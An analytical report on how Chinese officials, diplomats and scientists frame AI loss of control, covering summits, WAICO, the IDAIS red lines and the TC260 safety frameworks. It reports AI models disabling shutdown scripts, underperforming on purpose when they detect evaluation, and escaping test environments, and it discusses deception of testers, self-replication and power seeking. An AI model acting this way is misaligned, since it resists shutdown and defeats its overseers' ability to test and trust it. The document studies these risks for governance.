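# How Chinese officials and scientists frame AI existential risk and international security

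## Shared security: the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Since 2023, Chinese officials and scientists have said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control. This is usually called *loss of control* (失控), meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. At its worst, it would be an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that humans must keep the ability to stop AI systems. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. Between these dates, China issued its own principles for governing AI, signed some international declarations on AI but not others, and founded an intergovernmental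 organization in Shanghai.

Chinese officials mostly discuss these dangers as matters of security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treated security as a kind of claim. A speaker with some standing, such as a president or a ministry, tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. The thing to be protected, called the *referent object*, is often a state, but it can also be a ruling party or humanity as a whole. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures (secrecy, emergency powers, trade bans) that would otherwise look unjustified. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this process *securitization*. They set aside whether the threat is real, since a false alarm and a justified one have the same structure.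 The choice of referent object matters a great deal for AI because rival governments have a reason to work together if AI endangers humanity, but a reason not to if one country's AI endangers another country.

Safety and security are hard to tell apart in the Chinese texts because the word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety", as in a machine that does not hurt its user, and "security", as in protection from enemies. The state news agency Xinhua's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026) reports that the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, commits its members to developing AI in a direction that is 有益、安全、公平. The official English version, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese could equally be translated with "secure" as the middle word, which would suggest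 protection against hostile states and hackers. In 2023, the ministry's translators did use "secure" for the same word in a list of qualities that AI should have. Counts of how often China mentions AI "safety" in English therefore partly reflect translators' decisions.

Chinese sources also differ in how far they commit the state. Speeches by Xi Jinping carry the most weight. Documents from ministries and regulators, such as the foreign ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), come next, along with ambassadors' statements at the UN. Party journals such as *Qiushi* rank lower because their essays indicate what the leadership wants officials to think about but set no rules. Scientists come last. Some advise the government and a few are very well known, but the statements they sign don't commit the state. This rough ranking measures only authority, and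 some of the bluntest warnings about AI have come from the lower levels.

### China's position before the summit

The idea of shared security is older than China's interest in AI risk. At a summit in Shanghai in 2014, Xi proposed "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" for Asia. "Common" meant that no country should gain security at the expense of others, and "comprehensive" included non-military threats such as terrorism. "Cooperative" referred to dialogue, and "sustainable" tied security to economic development. Xi later proposed a similar worldwide program, the Global Security Initiative. In the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), AI is item 15 of 20 priorities for cooperation, between biosecurity and outer space. The government promises there to "prevent and manage potential security risks" from AI and other emerging technologies,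 but does not specify those risks. The four adjectives are still in general use. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had just applied them to security cooperation among the Mekong countries. Their presence in a text on AI is therefore weak evidence of any particular worry about AI.

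China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, was much more specific on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), which the United Kingdom chaired. In *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), he warned that AI's effects might exceed the limits of human understanding and that the technology could become a "runaway wild horse". He said countries should ensure "that risks beyond human control do not occur", test AI systems over their whole life cycle, and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also said leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

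This comes fairly close to what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. An official speaker named a danger to mankind in the UN body responsible for threats to peace. But Zhang proposed ethical norms, risk warnings, testing and further study by the Council, rather than exceptional measures. The significant threat to international peace and security that Zhang described was misuse of AI, particularly by terrorists or extremists. Zhang also complained that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others. That plainly meant the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the previous October. In this part of the speech, Zhang presented a government as a threat to other countries' right to develop.

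### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Both complaints reappeared three months later at a higher level of government, though with a different balance between them. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. The full text, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The preamble describes AI governance as a task that "bears on the future of humanity", asks all countries to commit to the four-adjective vision of security, and calls for equal emphasis on development and security.

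The Global AI Governance Initiative's most pointed proposal is that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". This position follows from the word "common" in Xi's formula. If no country may gain security at the expense of others, a government that withholds chips for its own protection is a source of insecurity. The Initiative separately calls on companies and governments to respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply with AI, and not to use AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The referent object in this proposal is the state and its political order.

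The Global AI Governance Initiative addresses the risk of losing control in its fifth proposal. China called for a system of testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", with stricter or looser management depending on the tier, and for research organizations to ensure "that AI always remains under human control". The Initiative does not define the tiers or say who would do the testing. In the last proposal, China supported a larger voice for developing countries and discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI.

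The Initiative does not mention extinction or catastrophe, and it has no category for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the ones that most worry people who fear a loss of control. It also leaves out the wild horse and the stop button. A summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), hints at the ministry's priorities. It reduces the Initiative to five core components, keeping the opposition to exclusive groups and the adjective "controllable" but dropping the sentence about human control. A press summary is limited evidence, but the Initiative itself, China's most authoritative statement on AI in 2023, used milder language about risk than China's ambassador had used in July.

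### What China signed at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The invitation to China was controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked then prime minister Rishi Sunak to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and an instrument of national security. Sunak replied in a speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who could speak for the government but ranked well below its top leaders. He spoke at the opening plenary.

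China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration goes further on risk than the Initiative. It singles out frontier AI and says that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. It says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that nobody fully understands the capabilities behind these risks. It does not mention extinction. Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), who began issuing joint statements that same autumn, used stronger terms, but they signed only for themselves.

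Signing the Bletchley Declaration obliged China to do very little that anyone could check. The signatories affirmed, recognized, encouraged and resolved, but they set no threshold or deadline and created no inspectorate. They agreed to work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on "respective risk-based policies". They also wrote twice that national approaches might differ with circumstances and legal frameworks, so China could keep its own risk categories and its own regulator. China made a political commitment to keep talking and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. It also accepted that AI could cause catastrophe unintentionally, and a Chinese official who later dismissed that risk as a Western fantasy would be contradicting the declaration.

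On the second day, Sunak brought together a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This was the arrangement closest to an actual safety measure, and the United States and its partners made it without China. That is unlikely to have reassured the Chinese government, which had just objected to exclusive groups.

The British government and Western news coverage put risk first in describing the summit, while Chinese state media reported its focus on safety but gave prominence to China's role in making rules. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the British government called the declaration a landmark and listed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the results. Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) opened with China's agreement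 to manage AI risk collectively. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) led with the delegation's appeal for cooperation and for more representation of developing countries. Gale and Xing's *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (2023), in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, reported Wu's offer to help build an "open, fair, and effective" international framework, which is nearly the Initiative's own wording. The headline of Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) named China alongside two Western powers. Wu also referred to the Initiative directly and asked for stronger management of the technology, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

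### The record at later summits

China has signed some of the declarations that followed Bletchley Park and not others. If alarm about catastrophe had brought it to that summit, one might expect it to have signed the more detailed safety texts that came later. The table includes the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that began in The Hague in February 2023.

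| Meeting | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on AI safety | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Blueprint for action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
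| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Pathways to action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China's absence from the signatories in Seoul in May 2024 is the most telling. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers undertook to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The Independent reported that the examples included help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight through deception. Zhang had described that risk at the Security Council, and the ministers were now agreeing to work on it. China took part in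 the talks but does not appear among the signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

China acted similarly on military AI. It endorsed the modest 2023 call to action but not the 2024 blueprint, which government representatives described as more action-oriented, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The blueprint included the principle that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, and AFP reported China's decision under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is misleading because the blueprint was not binding, so it banned nothing, and because Xi affirmed much the same principle two months later in a meeting with President Biden. China evidently could accept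 the idea, though it did not do so in that document.

By 2026 the United States was also withholding its endorsement. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the third military text, lists 45 endorsers, and neither the United States nor China is among them. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, identified it as the first outcome document in the series that neither country supported. Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that some countries were hesitant to sign joint agreements because of strains between Washington and its European allies.

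The texts China did sign after Bletchley are broader and require less of their signatories. The French government lists China among the signatories of the Paris statement. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) notes that the US and the UK did not sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that China and the US both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi centered on inclusive, human-centric development. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

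### A forum of China's own

While China was choosing among other governments' texts, it was also preparing an organization, WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China, one of 29 countries to sign, on 16 July 2026. The next day Xi announced the organization in a speech that also dealt with the danger of AI escaping control. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. In early November the Standing Committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026) gave the number of founding members as 38. WAICO rests on a treaty, whereas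 Bletchley and the later summit declarations are political statements.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European standards office in China, names the first 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States or any EU country. Only four of them, China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, were also among the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. SESEC describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which now works through the OECD. China was not among that partnership's fifteen founding members in 2020, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

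WAICO is in some tension with the Initiative. In 2023 China asked for an institution to emerge from discussions within the UN framework. According to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), WAICO operates outside the UN system. Its members still pledge to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. A decision-making Council and a Secretariat will run WAICO from Shanghai.

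The summits alone do not show whether China's record reflects concern about risk or a preference for forums where it has influence. The texts China did not sign were more specific, but South Korea, a US ally, also had a large part in writing them, so we would expect nearly the same signatures under either explanation. Many governments, including the American one, prefer vague declarations. The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence of concern, because China signed a text containing the word "catastrophic" even though it had little influence over the agenda and some British politicians wanted it excluded from the summit.

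WAICO is the better test of China's priorities because China could shape its agenda. Mitigating risk is among the organization's general aims, but the three work priorities that SESEC lists are capacity building, matching the supply of AI technology with demand, and support for the UN. None of them includes frontier models. SESEC also noted that most members have limited technical capabilities, which makes WAICO an odd place to negotiate over systems that only a few countries can build. Most likely, both motives are real, but when Chinese diplomats have to choose, they put access to the technology and a seat where the rules are made ahead of specific commitments on catastrophic risk. That could still change, since the Council has the power to set up working groups, including one on testing frontier models. In November 2026, the foreign ministry said the organization's focus was practical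 cooperation and capacity building in the Global South.

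## Red lines: what Chinese and Western scientists asked for together

Several of China's leading AI scientists have asked for the specific commitments on catastrophic risk that Chinese diplomats tend to treat as secondary. They did so mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists founded in October 2023. Two of the founders, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The other two were Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua.

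The group first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In a joint statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They asked governments to define *red lines*, meaning behaviors or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have, but did not list them. They also asked that governments be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies.

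### The Beijing statement

The list came out of the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a government-backed research center.

Thirteen of the roughly two dozen signatories were from China, according to the list IDAIS publishes. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan hold senior posts at Tsinghua, where Yao and Zhang have led research institutes and Xue directs an institute for international AI governance. BAAI's founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, chairman Huang Tiejun and director Wang Zhongyuan signed, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, the investor Tian Suning and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of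 foreign affairs. The industry signatories were Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Nobody signed for Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, and none of the thirteen is listed as holding a current government office.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues from three premises. The first is that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and that these risks could grow greatly as machines approach or surpass human intelligence. The second, which the signatories left mostly implicit, is that no state can prevent these risks alone, since a ban in one country does not protect against a system built in another. The third is that coordination among scientists and governments during the Cold War "helped avert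 thermonuclear catastrophe". The signatories concluded that humanity had to coordinate again, and proposed five red lines as a way to do it.

| Red line | Scope | Terms without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too. | "approval", "assistance" |
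| Power seeking | A system must not act to increase its power and influence unduly. | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | A system must not substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to breach the biological or chemical weapons convention. | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. | "serious", "equivalent" |
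| Deception | A system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. | "consistently" |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, so a model could cross one in a laboratory before doing any harm. The line on power seeking covers only what a system does, and by the time anyone noticed a violation, it might be too late to respond. The deception line is narrower than its name suggests, since a chatbot that lies about history does not cross it. A chatbot that can consistently hide its hacking ability from testers does.

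To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt matching rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result of an international audit of those rules. Multilateral institutions with enforcement powers would follow. The burden would be on developers to show, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

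The market sanction goes well beyond China's official position. Five months earlier, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China had defended every country's equal right to develop AI and objected to "unilateral coercive measures". An internationally agreed audit would not be unilateral, but it could still shut Chinese companies out of foreign markets.

### How far the nuclear precedent goes

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, traces the history behind the Cold War premise to a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The manifesto led to a meeting of about thirty scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences that followed with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, among others. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels is not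 neutral, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third IDAIS meeting.

The scientists' influence on those treaties is hard to judge, because governments had their own reasons to sign, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis. The precedent is also odd for Chinese signatories to invoke, because China stayed outside much of this coordination. It tested its first bomb in 1964, did not sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

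AI would also be harder to police. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities that inspectors can count, whereas private companies build most frontier AI for profit, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. But rivals may have a stronger common interest in preventing a loss of control than they had in limiting warheads, since no government gains from a system that nobody can direct. The precedent suggests that scientists from rival countries can work out the technical side of an agreement before their governments want one, but it doesn't show that governments could enforce an agreement on AI.

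### Who decides that a line has been crossed

The Beijing statement provides no test for what counts as explicit approval and names no body to rule on unclear cases. For example, if an engineer gives a model broad permission to manage a company's servers and the model copies itself onto a new one, it is unclear whether anyone explicitly approved the copy. The signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and asked for methods of measuring the lines to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

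IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed *early-warning thresholds*, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. National authorities would decide whether a model could proceed, while an international body would coordinate them and ensure that every state met minimum standards.

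The Venice signatories also called for research into how states could verify each other's claims, including through audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the materials that nuclear inspectors track, because they are physical objects. Describing AI safety as a "global public good" supports the case for shared funding. Like a stable climate, it would benefit every country whoever paid for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. The signatories set no numerical thresholds, and admitted that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist.

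Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had described the risks as largely still to come, whereas the scientists who signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025 wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked for red lines on behavior that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. The last request matters because deception weakens every other safeguard. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, passing the test reveals little about whether it would cross the remaining red lines.

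The fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists focused on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

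The London statement does not use the term "red line" and mentions loss of control only as a later risk. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) likewise puts critical infrastructure and national security first. The comparison with nuclear weapons was replaced by one with Chernobyl, an accident that made the public lose trust in a whole industry. This is probably an easier argument to make to governments, which already regard terrorism and damaged power grids as security problems.

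Nobody has settled how to apply the original lines. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out hacking operations that once took specialists weeks, but they did not say whether any had crossed the cyberattack line. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites a British government institute's report of 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during cyber tests. The tests caused no known harm, but the agents could still have crossed the Beijing line, because it covers what a system is able to do. They would have crossed it if they were able to cause serious losses on their own, and the Beijing signatories never specified how large a loss would be serious.

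### Zeng Yi's alternative and the call to prohibit superintelligence

Zeng Yi signed the Beijing statement and then helped write one of the more detailed criticisms of it. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, calls the statement's five red lines "somewhat ad hoc" and derives its own from how a catastrophe would unfold. First something triggers a failure, then the AI system begins to cause harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. The paper argues that red lines should remove likely triggers, allow a quick response to failures, or slow the spread.

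Zeng and colleagues proposed four red lines. AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight, help anyone target the public on a mass scale without consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure and ecosystems without authorization, or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity. The first, third and fourth roughly cover the five IDAIS lines. The second is new and includes mass surveillance and the manipulation of populations. Zeng and colleagues would allow exceptions with "societal approval", through either democratic processes or individual consent, but left the details open. This is a large gap, since a government could claim such approval for its own surveillance. They also acknowledged that the "critical decisions" people must keep control over still needed a definition.

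Their framework leaves out a scenario that matters a great deal for international security. If a country launched nuclear strikes because it feared its rivals' progress in AI, they would not count the catastrophe as AI-induced, because the AI itself would have done nothing.

Zeng has been blunter than most of his colleagues about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk to humans. The other prominent Chinese signatories have emphasized different points.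 Xue Lan complained on the same panel that international agreements on AI were fragmented, Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zhang Ya-Qin has mostly called for more investment in safety research.

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, also published an exchange between Zeng and the paper's commentator Peng Fei, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). The headline presents superintelligence as a serious public question, but the exchange is not an editorial and does not commit the party to any position.

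In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This is stricter than red lines, which let developers build more capable systems as long as these stay within limits. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also lists Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. Zhipu's chief executive has the same name, but the newsletter does not identify the company. It is less clear whether Zeng and Xue signed.

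### Chinese researchers with other priorities

The IDAIS signatories are a self-selected group, so their agreement may not reflect wider Chinese opinion. Prominent Chinese researchers who flatly deny extinction risk in public are hard to find, but some think about superintelligence quite differently. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai call its risks "existential", by which they mainly mean a change in how people live and what it means to be human. They want to move beyond the "binary opposition between humans and machines" through ethical contracts between people and AI systems, with people settling conflicts through deliberation.

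The Fudan report also contains an implicit objection to early-warning thresholds. Yang and colleagues doubt that AI develops along a continuous scale of levels, because superintelligence might be a break from earlier systems. If they are right, a threshold extrapolated from today's models might give no warning. But their alternative, a contract with AI systems, protects people only if those systems keep it. Getting them to do so reliably is the problem the IDAIS scientists started from.

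Company leaders have more often talked about other topics than debated the risk. At the 2025 World AI Conference, one executive said AI already wrote 70% of the code at his company and did 90% of its data analysis, according to Zhang Xinyue (2025). At the same event, Yao worried that the digital divide would grow if a few countries or corporations controlled the technology. This is close to the Chinese government's main concern, and it shows that scientists who fear extinction can also care about access. Executives who talk about productivity may think the risk is small, or may just be promoting their products.

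### Access and influence

The scientists have access to officials. On the second day in Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers. The organizers did not name the officials, and enthusiasm expressed to famous guests is weak evidence of support. In July 2025, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had also signed the Beijing statement, met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining. Chen sits on the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. Concordia AI points out that the official summary did not specify which risks they discussed.

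Some signatories also have standing roles close to the state. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and explains that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership. Xue, Yao and Fu are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of the state planning agency later confirmed that the association had government support.

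Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi might reflect the group's influence. They judged that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. They also found that the association's work had not yet led to substantive domestic safety policies, particularly rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

Zhang Ya-Qin has made the strongest claim that the dialogues influenced policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements to write policies and regulations. He is a founder of the dialogues, and the organizers' account quotes no example. A Chinese standards committee issued a national framework for AI safety that same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the dialogues influenced it.

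Shared wording is weak evidence too. In July 2026 Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, which resembles the Venice proposals. But Ambassador Zhang Jun had already asked the Security Council for risk warning and response mechanisms in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met. Zeng briefed the Council at the same meeting, so scientists may have reached diplomats by another route. Alternatively, both groups may have drawn on standard Chinese disaster-management terms.

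The clearest sign that the scientists' proposals have been taken up is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The framework contains red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, and an accompanying report tests 18 models against them. It turns several of the proposals into guidelines that developers can use, but no Chinese company has to follow them.

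## Loss of control: how the risk entered Chinese official documents

The Chinese government has its own AI safety framework. A standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), has published a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility in the first version, but by the third it was describing incidents that had already happened.

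### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The Initiative had called for AI to remain under human control but had not explained how people might lose that control. TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). AI might then compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places this scenario at the extreme end of a list of indirect effects, after job losses, electricity use and students who rely too heavily on AI.

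In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, which, like the break the Fudan researchers described, might come without warning. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC's website later carried an expert's interpretation of the principle, which The Straits Times describes as intended to guard against risks to human survival and development. A link between loss of control and human survival had therefore appeared on a regulator's website before it appeared in *Qiushi* in November 2026, although an expert's interpretation has less authority than the framework itself.

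TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), meaning that models optimize themselves and recursively improve. It called for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The earlier scenario was about what future AI might do, whereas TC260 believes this trend has begun.

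TC260 also described recent incidents. Some models had disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and some had deliberately done worse on tests when they detected that they were being evaluated. Others had broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 now lists the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, as a separate category, and the framework has an appendix on managing them.

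TC260 sorts risks into three groups. Intrinsic risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment, application risks from how people use AI, and derivative risks from AI's wider effects on society. In version 3.0, TC260 still classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it lists deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as intrinsic flaws, alongside made-up answers. This is practical, since engineers can test whether a model hides its abilities but can't really test whether AI will one day compete with humanity for power.

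The principles in version 3.0 include timely action against risks to "human survival and development" and to national security. TC260 also wants research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same paragraph it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

### Guidance for companies and rules for agents

The framework is not legally binding. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, says the government drafted version 2.0 with research organizations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat that version as evidence of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk.

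Guidance can still affect what companies do. In a CCTV News interview about version 3.0, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called it a yardstick that regulators could use when supervising companies, and said that following it would help companies earn users' trust. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a CAC-affiliated research institute described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components was still urgently needed.

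The CAC had already gone further on agents in May 2026, when it and other government bodies issued joint guidelines that require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

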